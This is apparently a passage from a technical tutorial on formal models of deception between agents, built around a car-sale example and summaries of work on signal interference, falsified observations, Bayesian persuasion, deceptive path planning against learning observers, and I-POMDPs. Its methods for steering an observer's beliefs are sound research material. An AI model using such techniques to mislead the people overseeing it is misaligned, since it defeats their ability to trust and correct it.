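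The model also has to include silence among the listener's observations, as a null message. If the channel loses one message in ten, the listener should receive the null message in those cases too, so it cannot tell whether a message was lost or the seller chose to say nothing.

### Making a signal less informative

An agent can also interfere with the other's evidence without saying anything. Emmons and colleagues define this using an ordering of signals that goes back to the statistician David Blackwell in the early 1950s. Suppose one signal has probabilities P(o | s) and another has probabilities P̂(ô | s). The second is at most as informative as the first if there is a random rule F that produces it from the first without knowing the state:

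P̂(ô | s) = Σₒ F(ô | o) P(o | s) for every state s

For example, suppose one in four verdicts from the mechanic who is right 80% of the time is reversed at random. A good car now passes with probability 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65, and a bad car passes with probability 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35, so the resulting test is right 65% of the time. The 65% test cannot be turned into the 80% test, because that would require passing a car with probability 1.5 after a favourable verdict. The 80% test is therefore strictly more informative.

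Whatever the prior and the rewards, a buyer acting alone never does worse with the more informative signal, because the buyer could always apply F to it and act on the result. At the prior of 0.4, the reversals cut the value of the test from 0.20 to 0.05.

Some signals can't be ranked this way. For example, suppose a lenient test passes every good car and half of the bad ones. Neither this test nor the 80% test can produce the other, and which is better depends on the buyer's prior. At a prior of 0.4, a buyer averages 0.20 by following the 80% test and 0.10 by following the lenient test. At 0.7, the averages are 0.50 and 0.55.

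Emmons and colleagues call an action *observation-interfering* if another available action would have had the same effect on the state and the immediate rewards but given the other agent a more informative signal, whatever the other agent did. For example, the seller might distract the mechanic during the test, so that the verdict is right only 65% of the time. (If the buyer can skip the test, the definition needs slight loosening, because distracting the mechanic makes no difference when the buyer does so.) Requiring equal effects excludes actions that reduce information as a side effect of doing something useful. They also define interference for whole policies, which covers failures to act. For example, an agent that knows a door is locked could reveal this by trying the handle in front of the other agent, so it interferes if it leaves the door alone.

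### Falsified readings

In the remaining case, the buyer sees a reading that someone has altered. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, model this with an adversary who knows the true state s and chooses what the agent sees from a set of permitted readings B(s). The set limits how far the reading can depart from the truth, so a forger might be able to turn "major fault" into "minor fault" but not into "no fault". The next state still depends on the true state and the agent's action.

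The seller's action determines what the buyer observes, whether the seller sends a message or forges a mechanic's report. The buyer can tell that a message came from the seller, but a forged report looks exactly like one the mechanic might have written. The buyer's observation therefore has to be the same symbol for a forged report as for the genuine report it imitates.

Zhang and Zhu (2020), in *Deceptive Kernel Function on Observations of Discrete POMDP*, measured how much falsified readings can harm an agent that doesn't expect them. They used two standard problems. The first was a version of the tiger problem in which the penalty for opening the wrong door is only −20 and the game ends when a door opens. The agent chose its actions using a linear approximation of the value function. The second was RockSample, in which a rover drives around a map with eight rocks, checks whether they are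 good using a sensor that is less accurate at longer range, and decides which to sample. The rover planned with POMCP, which simulates many possible futures from sampled states that fit its observations.

Zhang and Zhu altered the readings by making the sensor less accurate, replacing its output with a random reading, or always giving the wrong answer. In the tiger problem, these changes lowered the probability of a correct reading from 0.85 to 0.6, 0.5 and 0, respectively.

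| | Working sensor | Less accurate | Random | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger: average discounted return | 4.42 | −2.91 | −7.61 | −19.50 |
| Tiger: correct doors in 1,000 games | 895 | 623 | 488 | 0 |
| Tiger: average number of listens | 1.33 | 1.42 | 5.20 | 1.28 |
| RockSample: average discounted return | 15.26 | 13.78 | 8.93 | 5.68 |
| RockSample: average rocks sampled | 1.34 | 1.15 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
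| RockSample: average checks | 4.37 | 4.50 | 5.74 | 5.57 |

The random readings kept the tiger agent listening because they often contradicted one another, so its belief kept returning to roughly even odds. In 33 of the 1,000 games it opened neither door, and in extreme cases it was still undecided after 50 steps. In RockSample, the random readings did harm mainly by making the rover pass up good rocks. Of the falsified readings about rocks it later reached, 513 came before it passed up a good rock and only 8 came before it sampled a bad one. Giving POMCP more simulations and a larger sample of states made little difference.

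These losses combine lost information and false beliefs, which Blackwell's ordering helps to separate. A sensor that always indicates the wrong one of two doors is perfectly informative, because an agent that knew about the fault could listen once, open the door the growl came from, and earn 8.5, nearly twice the return with the working sensor. The entire fall to −19.50 therefore comes from the agent's false belief about its sensor. With the 60% sensor, even an agent that knew the true accuracy could earn only about −2.8, so almost all of that loss comes from missing information. The RockSample figures are harder to interpret because, in Zhang and Zhu's version, sampling a good rock is rewarded only if the rover also believes that it is good, whereas rewards in a standard POMDP depend on states and actions, not beliefs.

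Zhang and Zhu's falsification follows a fixed rule, so it measures how vulnerable an agent is, but no one in the model chooses to deceive. In the model of Kaplowitz and colleagues, an adversary chooses each reading, and the agent chooses its policy expecting this. They tested a short version of the Atari game Freeway, in which the agent makes 12 decisions and can't be sure which of two similar screens it started from. The agent's value was 0.857 with no adversary. It fell to 0.817 when both sides could use their memory of earlier play, and to about 0.759 when neither could. Memory helped the agent notice manipulation, but it can also help the adversary. In a small game they built by hand, the agent's value was 0.25 when neither side could use memory and 0 when both could.

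### The car sale in full

The table describes a single sale in which half the sellers are honest and the rest are opportunists who say whatever pays best. The mechanic reports only to the buyer, and f is the fee for a test.

| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Agents | Seller (1) and buyer (2) |
| States | (condition, type, stage), where the condition is good or bad, the type is honest or opportunist, and the stage is deal, talk, test or decide; plus a closed state |
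| Initial distribution | Good with probability 0.4 and honest with probability 0.5, independently; the stage is deal |
| Seller's actions | At talk, an opportunist says "good" or "bad" and an honest seller says whichever is true; otherwise wait |
| Buyer's actions | At test, test or skip; at decide, buy or decline; otherwise wait |
| Transitions | Condition and type never change; the stage moves from deal to talk, test, decide and then closed |
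| Seller's reward | 1 if the buyer buys, otherwise 0 |
| Buyer's reward | 1 for buying a good car, −1 for buying a bad one, −f for a test, otherwise 0 |
| Observations after deal | The seller sees the condition and type; the buyer sees nothing |
| Observations after talk | Both observe what the seller said |
| Observations after test | If there was a test, the buyer sees a verdict that matches the condition with probability 0.8; the seller sees nothing |
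| Observations after decide | Both see whether there was a sale |
| Discount factor | 1 |

This gives 2 × 2 × 4 + 1 = 17 states. The model includes the deal stage, in which nobody does anything, because observations in a POSG come after actions and the seller has to see the car before speaking. Kovařík and colleagues use an initial state with no active players for the same purpose.

The modeller can add actions that give the seller other ways to mislead. At the talk stage, silence is a third option. At the test stage, the seller can distract the mechanic, which lowers the 0.8 to 0.65, or forge the report so that the buyer sees a favourable verdict whatever the mechanic found. If the seller instead tampers with the car before the test, the state has to record the tampering because it affects a later observation.

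Splitting a sale into stages also affects discounting. Kaplowitz and colleagues split each step of their problem into two stages, one for the adversary and one for the agent, so they use √γ as the discount factor for each stage and scale up the rewards to compensate. The car sale needs no such adjustment because γ is 1. If sales repeated with a discount of 0.9 per sale, each of the four stages would need a discount of about 0.974.

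In a second sale, the seller's type carries over, but the model has to draw a new car. If it does so straight after the decide stage, the new state s′ no longer contains the first car's condition, so the buyer can't learn it from an observation that depends only on s′ and the actions. The modeller can add a stage in which the buyer learns the condition before the next car arrives, or use the observation function of Kovařík and colleagues, which also depends on the old state.

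### Common mistakes

A common mistake is to treat lies as noise, for example by fixing the probability that the buyer hears "good" about a bad car at 0.5. Nobody in the model then chooses to lie. Kaplowitz and colleagues note that a standard POMDP has fixed observation probabilities and so can't represent their adversary. The modeller can detect the mistake by changing the seller's incentives and solving the model again. If the seller has to pay a fine of 2 for selling a bad car as a good one, an opportunist should stop lying, but lies modelled as noise will be just as frequent as before.

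Rewards can also reveal the hidden state. Kovařík and colleagues point out that a player needn't know what reward it received, just as a thief may take a wallet without looking inside. But many learning programs give the agent its reward at every step. If the mechanic waives the fee for bad cars, a buyer who sees the bill before deciding knows the car's condition for certain. A buyer who does too well is a sign of such a leak. If the opportunists call every car good and the test is free, the best buyer in the table above buys a good car in 32% of all deals and a bad one in 6%, for an average payoff of 0.26. A buyer who averages close to 0.4 must be learning the condition in some other way.

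The list of available actions can leak information too. If a program offers the buyer an extra option only when the car is bad, the buyer can infer the car's condition from the list of actions. Kaplowitz and colleagues therefore require the uninformed player to have the same actions in all states it can't tell apart. The informed player's actions may differ from state to state, as the honest seller's do.

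A subtler mistake is to assign the penalty for deception to the wrong agent. Zhang and Zhu wanted to penalize falsification, but their model had no deceiver to penalize, so in one experiment they gave the rover a reward of 1 for every deceptive reading. When the readings were random, the rover then made 36 checks per run instead of 5.5, and its undiscounted return rose above its return with a working sensor. Modeling the deceiver as a separate agent with its own reward would avoid this.

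If observations depend only on the state, as in O(o | s′), the agents can't communicate, because what the seller says doesn't affect what the buyer observes. The modeller can check for this by reversing the seller's message and seeing whether the buyer's observations change. If the software doesn't allow observations to depend on actions, the modeller can store the latest message in the state instead.

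A listener may ignore the speaker even when the model is implemented correctly. Garrido-Merchán notes that every equilibrium of a game without messages remains an equilibrium when players can send messages that don't directly affect payoffs, with the speaker sending messages unrelated to the facts and the listener ignoring them. To distinguish this outcome from a broken channel, the modeller can make every seller honest and retrain the buyer. If the buyer still ignores the seller's messages, it either isn't receiving them or hasn't learned to use them.

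## Computing beliefs when the evidence is another agent's message

Because the seller's word depends on a policy that the buyer usually can't see, the buyer has to supply a model of that policy before learning anything from the word "good". If π̂(m | s) is the probability, in the buyer's model, that the seller sends message m in state s, the update is

b′(s) ∝ π̂(m | s) b(s)

Here, π̂ is the buyer's model of the seller's policy, which may differ from the seller's actual policy π. The formula has no transition term because the seller's message does not change the car.

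### Three buyers hear the same word

Suppose three buyers each start with a belief of 0.4 that a car is good, and the seller tells each of them it is good. The first treats sellers' statements like readings from an instrument that is right 90% of the time. The second knows that this seller calls every car good. The third thinks half of all sellers are honest and the rest always say "good".

The calculation is simplest in odds. Before the seller speaks, the odds that the car is good are 0.4 to 0.6, or 2/3. When the seller says "good", the buyer multiplies these odds by the probability of hearing "good" if the car is good, divided by the probability of hearing it if the car is bad, using the probabilities in the buyer's model.

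| Buyer's model of sellers | "Good" about a good car | "Good" about a bad car | Ratio | Belief after "good" | How often sellers should say "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% reliable | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.857 | 42% |
| Always say "good" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 100% |
| Half honest, half always say "good" | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.571 | 70% |

The first and third buyers buy and the second declines. All three applied Bayes' rule correctly, so only facts about sellers can show which is right.

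Each buyer can check their model without buying anything, by comparing how often sellers say "good" with the last column. Under the first buyer's 90% model, the probability that ten sellers in a row say "good" is 0.42¹⁰, or about 1 in 5,900, so a buyer who hears this should look for another model. A match doesn't prove a model right, though. Sellers who said "good" about a random 70% of cars would match the third buyer's prediction even though their messages conveyed nothing about the cars, so the buyer also needs to find out how some of the cars turned out.

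The third buyer is uncertain about the seller as well as the car, and has to update both together:

| Seller and car | Before | After "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, good car | 0.2 | 0.286 |
| Honest, bad car | 0.3 | 0 |
| Opportunist, good car | 0.2 | 0.286 |
| Opportunist, bad car | 0.3 | 0.429 |

After the seller says "good", the belief that the car is good rises to 0.571, while the belief that the seller is honest falls from 0.5 to 0.286. The belief in honesty falls because opportunists always say "good" and honest sellers say it only 40% of the time. If the seller had said "bad", the buyer could have been certain that the seller was honest and the car was bad.

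The buyer has to keep the whole table because the two beliefs are now linked. If the mechanic passes the car, the belief that it is good rises from 0.571 to 0.842, and the belief that the seller is honest rises from 0.286 to 0.421, although the mechanic tested only the car. A program that stored 0.571 and 0.286 as separate numbers would not update the belief about the seller. It would also assign a probability of 0.12 to an honest seller having called a bad car good, which can't happen.

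### How many sellers have to be honest

The buyer expects to gain from buying when the odds that the car is good are above 1. The odds start at 2/3, so hearing "good" has to multiply them by more than 1.5. Suppose a share h of sellers is honest and the rest always say "good". Then every seller with a good car says "good", and so does a share 1 − h of sellers with bad cars. Hearing "good" therefore multiplies the odds by 1/(1 − h), which is above 1.5 when h is above one third.

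The threshold depends on the prior. If only 20% of cars were good, the odds would start at 1/4, so the word would have to multiply them by more than 4, which would require more than three quarters of sellers to be honest.

### Can a buyer who knows the seller's policy be deceived?

A buyer who knows how often sellers lie can allow for it, so it is hard to see how lying could work on that buyer. Suppose the third buyer's model is correct and sellers offer 1,000 cars, of which 400 are good. Half of the sellers would lie about a bad car, so sellers say "good" about all 400 good cars and about 300 of the 600 bad ones. Of the 700 cars that they call good, 400 are good. That is 57.1%, which matches what the buyer believes, so the buyer's beliefs are calibrated.

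Emmons and colleagues prove in general that a listener who knows the game and the speaker's fixed policy can form calibrated beliefs about the state, even if the speaker is interfering with the listener's observations. If the speaker changes policy between rounds, the listener also needs to know the rule for those changes. A listener who doesn't know the policy can start from a probability distribution over possible policies, and the resulting beliefs are calibrated if that distribution is. Interference makes the listener more uncertain but doesn't bias its beliefs, so Emmons and colleagues avoid calling it "deception".

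In 300 of the 1,000 cases, the buyer still loses 1 after hearing "good" about a bad car and raising their belief that it is good from 0.4 to 0.571. These buyers would have done better to hear nothing. In the other 300 cases with a bad car, an honest seller says it is bad and the buyer's belief drops to 0. The average belief across all the bad cars is 0.286, which is closer to the truth than the initial 0.4.

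The same holds for other numbers. If the buyer knows the policy, the average belief over all cars must equal the prior. Messages that raise the belief are, by definition, more common with good cars than with bad ones, so the average for good cars can't be lower than the average for bad cars. Sellers of bad cars, taken together, therefore can't push the average belief about their cars above the prior of 0.4. An opportunist can still mislead an individual buyer, but only because honest sellers of bad cars send different messages.

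A Bayesian listener makes systematic errors only if its model of the speaker is wrong. If every seller always says "good", the first buyer expects to gain 0.714 per purchase and instead loses 0.2. The third buyer's more careful model can also be wrong. If only 20% of sellers are honest, 45.5% of the cars called good are good, but the buyer still believes that 57.1% are and loses an average of 0.08 per car on offer. To fool a Bayesian repeatedly, a speaker therefore has to influence the listener's model of the speaker, for example by building a reputation for honesty.

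Writers disagree about what to call the calibrated case. The online essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* describes a predator that copies the mating signal of its prey. Once the prey have adapted, the signal is no more likely to come from a mate than from a predator, and the essay questions whether it is still deceptive. Sobel's *Lying and Deception in Games* (2020) proposes definitions under which players who correctly anticipate each other's policies can still lie and deceive.

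### Perfect Bayesian equilibrium

The buyer's model of the seller has to come from somewhere. Game theorists usually derive it from the assumption that both parties are playing well. In an overview of formal models of persuasion, Little (2023) describes a rational listener as one who understands the speaker's strategy, updates by Bayes' rule and acts rationally on the result. A *perfect Bayesian equilibrium* consists of a policy and beliefs for each player such that

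- at every point where a player moves, the player's policy is the best available given the player's beliefs and the others' policies;
- the beliefs follow from those policies by Bayes' rule wherever Bayes' rule applies.

In terms of the update formula, the second condition requires π̂ = π, so the buyer's model of the seller is correct.

When half of the sellers are honest, one of the equilibria is the one the third buyer assumes. Opportunists always say "good", and the buyer buys after "good" and declines after "bad". The buyer's belief is 0.571 after "good" and 0 after "bad", so both decisions are right. An opportunist who said "bad" would lose the sale.

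Now suppose that all sellers are opportunists and the buyer knows it. If one word led to a sale more often than the other, every seller would use it, whatever the car. Hearing it would then leave the buyer's belief that the car is good at 0.4, and the buyer would decline. So no equilibrium has any sales. In the simplest one, called a *babbling equilibrium*, the seller's words don't depend on the car's quality and the buyer ignores them. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, because the words carry no information and don't affect the buyer's decision. This outcome is worse for both sides than selling the good cars, which make up 40% of the total.

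Honest sellers don't always prevent this. If half the sellers are honest, there is also an equilibrium in which opportunists describe every car wrongly. Their messages cancel out those of the honest sellers, so either word leaves the buyer's belief at 0.4 and the buyer never buys. The opportunists lose nothing by lying, because neither word would get them a sale. Modellers should therefore check for other equilibria before reporting one as the only equilibrium of a game with messages.

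Bayes' rule doesn't define a belief after a message that the players' policies rule out. If every seller says "good", the probability of hearing "bad" is zero, and the formula divides zero by zero. The definition of equilibrium then lets the modeller choose the buyer's belief. If the buyer would respond to "bad" by putting the probability of a good car at 0.5 or less and declining, the equilibrium holds. If the buyer would take "bad" as proof of a good car, every seller would switch to saying "bad" and the equilibrium would fail. A program that updates beliefs on messages likewise needs a rule for messages that its model of the speaker rules out.

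### When the seller can commit to a rule

Suppose the seller can have an inspection firm label the cars and can publish the rule the firm must follow. The buyer then knows π because the seller has announced it and can't depart from it. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, ask what a sender can achieve in this position. They point out that Bayes' rule fixes only the average of the listener's later beliefs, so the sender can choose how those beliefs are spread around it.

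The seller's best rule is to label every good car "good" along with two thirds of the bad ones. A car labelled "good" is then good with probability 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.5. This makes the buyer indifferent, and if the buyer buys when indifferent, the seller sells 80% of all cars. If the buyer needs a small expected gain to buy, the seller can label slightly fewer bad cars "good" and sell just under 80%.

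No rule can do better. Each sale needs a belief of at least 0.5 and the beliefs must average 0.4, so at most 0.4 / 0.5 = 80% of cars can sell.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's example of a prosecutor and a judge has the same structure. The defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, while the prosecutor always wants a conviction. By the same arithmetic, the prosecutor can obtain convictions in up to 60% of cases, even though the judge knows exactly how the prosecutor selects the evidence.

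For larger problems, a modeller can find the best rule by linear programming. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, give the standard form, in which each message is a recommended action and the constraints ensure that the listener wants to follow it. If the firm recommends buying a good car with probability x and a bad car with probability y, the seller's problem is to

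maximise 0.4x + 0.6y, subject to 0.4x − 0.6y ≥ 0

The first expression is the share of cars sold, and the constraint requires that a buyer who follows a recommendation to buy doesn't lose on average. The solution is x = 1 and y = 2/3. The seller needs only as many messages as the buyer has actions.

The table compares this rule with the cases where sellers speak for themselves, when the buyer knows how many sellers are honest and opportunists always say "good".

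| Sellers | Bad cars called "good" | Belief after "good" | Cars sold | Buyer's average gain per car offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | None | 1 | 40% | 0.4 |
| Half honest | Half | 0.571 | 70% | 0.1 |
| Committed to the best rule | Two thirds | 0.5 | 80% | 0 |
| All opportunists | All | 0.4 | None | 0 |

An opportunistic seller who only promised to follow the rule would gain nothing. The rule requires the seller to call a third of the bad cars bad, but without a binding commitment the seller would call those good too. The buyer would expect this and stop buying. Commitment therefore helps the seller by preventing these lies.

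Frechette (2017) presents cheap talk and persuasion as two ends of one range. In his framework, the message comes from the sender's announced rule with some probability, which is 0 in cheap talk and 1 in Bayesian persuasion. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies the middle of the range, using the example of a central bank that sometimes follows an official rule in its report and sometimes reports whatever a political leader wants. A firm must decide how much to invest without knowing which kind of report it has read.

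In the car sale, suppose the inspection firm follows the published rule with probability c and otherwise takes a bribe and lets the seller choose the label. The seller can still sell 80% of cars if c is at least one third, but has to publish a stricter rule to make up for the bribes. At c = 1/2, the rule can label only a third of the bad cars "good". At c = 1/3, it must label every car truthfully, as in a market where a third of sellers are honest. If c falls even slightly below one third, sales drop to zero.

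Some senders don't need a binding rule. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), the sender gathers evidence in private and chooses which results to show, but can't fake them. The receiver doesn't know how many experiments the sender could run, so it can't tell whether some results are missing. Under general conditions, the sender still does as well as with full commitment. Li and colleagues note that long acquaintance can also come close to commitment, because each side learns the other's strategy.

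### The victim's belief as part of the state

A deceiver tries to steer the victim's belief. In *Deception in Optimal Control*, Ornik and Topcu (2018) treat this as a planning problem for one agent. They add the victim's belief B to the state, so the deceiver plans over pairs (s, B). They also replace the ordinary reward R(s, a) with a *belief-induced reward* L(s, B, a), which can depend on what the victim believes. A function f gives the probability of the victim's next belief. If that probability depends only on the current state, belief and action, the deceiver's problem is an ordinary MDP and can be solved by standard methods.

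The dishonest seller who admitted that one car was bad in order to sell another was solving this kind of problem.

Often the deceiver can't see what the victim believes. The deceiver then has to keep a probability distribution over the victim's possible beliefs and update it after each action:

Pr′(B′) = Σ_B f(B′ | s, B, a) Pr(B)

This is the transition step of the POMDP update, with the victim's belief as the hidden part of the state. Ornik and Topcu note that the result is a mixed-observability MDP, a kind of POMDP in which the agent sees part of the state and not the rest. For example, if the buyer has had a bad car tested in private, the seller should think that the buyer's belief is 0.143 with probability 0.8 and 0.727 with probability 0.2. (Once the buyer also models the seller's beliefs, the two are reasoning about each other, which takes more machinery.)

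Ornik and Topcu's main example has robbers moving on a grid with three banks. The robbers want to reach a particular bank and stay there, and the cops can see every move but don't know which bank is the target. The cops suspect one bank at a time. At each step they keep suspecting the same bank with probability 0.9, and otherwise switch to one of the banks that the robbers got closer to with their last move. At the target, the robbers earn 10 per step while the cops suspect a different bank and lose 10 per step while the cops suspect the right one.

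If robbers take the shortest path to a bank and stay there, the cops eventually catch on, and the robbers' reward averages −10 per step in the long run. The best deceptive policy is to stay at the bank until the cops catch on, walk towards another bank until the cops change their minds, and then come back. In simulations of 2,000 steps, this policy averaged about 3.9 per step.

The robbers didn't need exact knowledge of the cops. Those who knew only that the chance of a change of mind was between 0.05 and 0.2, and planned for the worst case, averaged about 3.5. Robbers who couldn't see the cops' suspicions did worse than that, but much better than those who went straight to the bank. Ornik and Topcu didn't let these robbers learn from their own rewards, although they could have inferred immediately from a reward of −10 that the cops had the right bank.

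The robbers' reward depends on what they are allowed to do as well as on what they know. Banning them from visiting one of the two false banks hardly changed their reward, because they could still use the other as a decoy, but banning them from both reduced it sharply.

The cops keep falling for the same feint because their update rule treats each approach to a bank as a sign of real interest. Their model of the robbers is wrong, and they have no memory to correct it with. Ornik and Topcu acknowledge that their adversary is easy to trick. Their method finds the best way to exploit a given observer, so the results are little evidence of how well deception would work against a better observer.

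### Hiding a destination from people

The obvious test is to try such methods on human observers. Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021), in *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, did this with an agent that has to reach one of several known goals without revealing which. Their model of the observer is Bayesian:

Pr(G | path) ∝ Pr(path | G) Pr(G)

The term Pr(path | G) plays the role of π̂, since it describes how the observer expects an agent with goal G to move. Savas and colleagues assume that the observer considers short paths more likely than long ones, and a parameter α controls how much more likely. The observer expects perfect efficiency when α is near zero and increasingly aimless wandering as α grows.

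The agent then chooses a policy that is sure to reach the true goal but keeps that goal looking less likely than some decoy for as much of the route as possible. Savas and colleagues compute this policy by linear programming. If α is large, the observer can't infer anything about the goal from the agent's path. The agent can mislead only an observer who draws conclusions from its actions, so in this case it takes the shortest route.

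In the first experiment, 320 people recruited online saw part of a path on a small grid with two possible goals and guessed which one the agent was heading for. They guessed wrong ten times as often when the agent used the new method as when it took the shortest path, and twice as often as when it used an earlier method that improved a path by small local changes. A simple rule of going to the decoy first also fooled people significantly more often than the shortest path or the earlier method.

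The second experiment had 240 people and four possible goals. The new method now beat the simple rule, but it had no significant advantage over the local method in people's first guesses. It did better than both methods when Savas and colleagues also asked for a second guess and counted only the people who got both guesses wrong.

In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) told their 69 participants that the agent might be hiding its destination. After a quarter of the path, the participants were still guessing little better than chance. The warning also affected how they read honest agents, whose destinations they tended to guess wrong at first. Liu and colleagues think this was because the participants expected a bluff.

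A listener's model of the speaker can also be too suspicious. A buyer who assumes that every seller is an opportunist never buys a bad car, but if half the sellers are honest, that buyer gives up an average gain of 0.1 per car.

### Observers that learn

An observer who meets the same deceiver many times can use that experience to improve its model of the deceiver. How much this helps depends on what the observer can learn. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies opponents who count how often a player has chosen each action and treat those frequencies as a forecast. The paper compares the most the player can earn by exploiting these forecasts with the most it could earn by announcing a fixed, possibly random, strategy and sticking to it, and calls the difference the *deception bonus*.

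In one game, the player chooses a or b. The opponent wins 1 from the player by matching the choice and loses 1 to the player by choosing the other letter. The opponent can also choose a safe option, c, which pays the opponent almost nothing and the player nothing. If the player announces a strategy, the best one is to choose a and b equally often, which earns 0. But suppose the player instead alternates, starting with b. After the first b, the opponent has seen more b's than a's, so it expects another b, chooses b, and loses 1 when the player chooses a. The counts are then equal, so the opponent chooses c in the next round. This cycle repeats, and the player wins 1 every other round.

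An opponent who keeps only totals can't detect even this simple pattern, however long the game goes on, because learning corrects only the kinds of error that the learner's model can represent. Ahmadi and colleagues also show that the bonus can be arbitrarily large in some games and zero in others. It is zero, for instance, when the opponent has one action that is best whatever the player does, because the opponent's forecast then doesn't affect which action it chooses.

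Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, used a more capable learner as the observer, a neural network that they first trained on honest paths. In each of 400 episodes, the observer saw roughly the first half of a path on a large grid and assigned a probability to each of five possible goals. It then received the full path and the true goal and updated itself.

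Methods that produce a fixed style of deceptive path worked at first, because the observer had seen few such paths, but they steadily became less effective. By the last episode, the observer identified the true goal early in the path. An agent that adjusted its policy after each episode also became less effective, because it was always responding to the observer's previous model.

Cao and colleagues' own planner also adjusts after each episode, but after every second episode it revises the policy it starts from as well. To do this, it calculates how the observer's learning will change the results of its later adjustments. Throughout the 400 episodes, this planner kept the observer's probability for the true goal lower than any other method did, though its paths were slightly longer. Most of the advantage disappeared when the calculation extended only one episode ahead.

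In a further test, pirates chased the agent towards whichever goal the observer thought most likely. As the observer gained experience, the pirates caught agents of every kind more often, though the rate rose most slowly for the new planner, which anticipates the observer. The setting also favoured the deceiver, because after each episode the observer shared its full list of probabilities, which a real adversary would have good reason to keep secret.

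## Modelling agents that reason about each other's beliefs

The robbers in Ornik and Topcu's grid world could assume that the cops' suspicions changed by a fixed rule. A car buyer is harder to plan against, because the buyer thinks about why the seller says "good", and a careful seller will allow for that. Each must model the other as a decision maker who has beliefs about them. The interactive POMDP (I-POMDP), the main model for the inside view, lets one agent plan in this situation.

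### Putting the other agent into the state

Call the planning agent i and the other agent j. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, start from an ordinary POMDP and enlarge its hidden state. If S is the set of physical states and Mⱼ is the set of models of j that i considers possible, then i's *interactive states* are pairs of the two:

ISᵢ = S × Mⱼ

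A *subintentional* model of j predicts j's behaviour without giving j goals or beliefs. For example, a subintentional model of a car seller might predict that the seller calls every car good. An *intentional* model treats j as a rational agent with a belief and a *frame*. The frame lists j's actions, observations, transition and observation probabilities, rewards, and how j weighs rewards over time. Given a belief and a frame, agent i can predict what j will do by solving j's decision problem. The belief changes as j learns, but the frame stays fixed.

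For example, a seller who knows that a car is bad and that the buyer has had it tested privately must consider two interactive states, one for each belief the test could have given the buyer. If the seller is also unsure how much the buyer would gain from a good car, each possible gain needs its own frame, and the number of interactive states grows with the number of frames.

### Why deception is still possible

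Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that an agent's actions can't directly change another agent's model in Mⱼ, and that an agent can't directly observe that model. These assumptions keep the I-POMDP close to a POMDP, because the transition and observation probabilities only need to cover physical states and actions.

An agent can still deceive another under this assumption, which rules out only changing the other's beliefs directly, something Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare to mind control. The seller can't set the buyer's belief to 0.9, but can influence it by saying "good", hiding a dent or distracting the mechanic, because the buyer updates the belief from what they observe.

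The framework can also represent interference with the other agent's senses. The modeller adds whatever affects the senses to the physical state, such as a variable for whether the mechanic is distracted. The framework can't represent a program that rewrites the memory where another program stores its beliefs, unless the modeller drops the assumption that agents can't directly change each other's beliefs.

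### The nested belief update

After acting and observing something, agent i has to update its belief about the physical state and about j's belief together. If i knows j's frame, the update is

b′ᵢ(s′, b′ⱼ) ∝ Σ bᵢ(s, bⱼ) Pr(aⱼ | bⱼ) T(s′ | s, aᵢ, aⱼ) Oᵢ(oᵢ | s′, aᵢ, aⱼ) Oⱼ(oⱼ | s′, aᵢ, aⱼ) τ(bⱼ, aⱼ, oⱼ, b′ⱼ)

where the sum runs over the old state s, j's old belief bⱼ, j's action aⱼ and j's observation oⱼ. The factors T and Oᵢ play the same part as in a POMDP. The other three are new:

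- Pr(aⱼ | bⱼ) is the probability that j takes action aⱼ. Agent i finds it by solving j's problem at belief bⱼ. If several actions are equally good for j, they get equal probabilities, and all other actions get zero.
- Oⱼ is the probability that j observes oⱼ, which i usually can't see.
- τ is 1 if an agent with belief bⱼ who did aⱼ and saw oⱼ would arrive at b′ⱼ, and 0 otherwise.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate the update with a two-agent version of the tiger problem, in which growls are again 85% accurate. Each agent also hears a creak when the other opens a door, and creaks are 90% accurate. If either agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door.

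Suppose i has no idea where the tiger is and knows that j has no idea either. Solving j's problem shows that j will listen, so j's belief that the tiger is on the left will become either 0.85 or 0.15. Agent i also listens, and hears a growl on the left and no creak. Before the growl, i gives probability 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425 to the case where the tiger is on the left and j has heard it there. Treating the other cases in the same way, and then weighting each by how well it fits i's own growl, gives these results:

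| Tiger | j's belief in "left" | Before i's growl | After i's growl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.7225 |
| Left | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.1275 |
| Right | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.0225 |
| Right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.1275 |

Agent i now believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is on the left. It also believes with probability 0.745 that j considers the left more likely, although it has not observed what j heard.

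Tracking j's belief helps i predict what j will do. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare i with an agent that treats j as noise and always expects j to open each door with probability 0.1 and to listen with probability 0.8. Suppose that i starts a three-step game without knowing what j believes, listens, and hears a growl on the left and no creak. Agent i then expects j to listen with probability 0.966, so it can rely more on the growls it has heard, since j is unlikely to have moved the tiger between them. A creak would suggest that the tiger has moved and that j now has no idea where it is, so i should disregard the earlier growls but can expect j to keep listening for the next two steps.

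### Levels of reasoning

Agent j's belief may itself cover i's beliefs, and those may cover j's. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi cut this regress off by building the models from the bottom up. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical state and treats everyone else's actions as noise, so its problem is an ordinary POMDP. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the physical state and about level-0 or subintentional models of the other agent. In general,

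ISᵢ,ₗ = S × Mⱼ,ₗ₋₁

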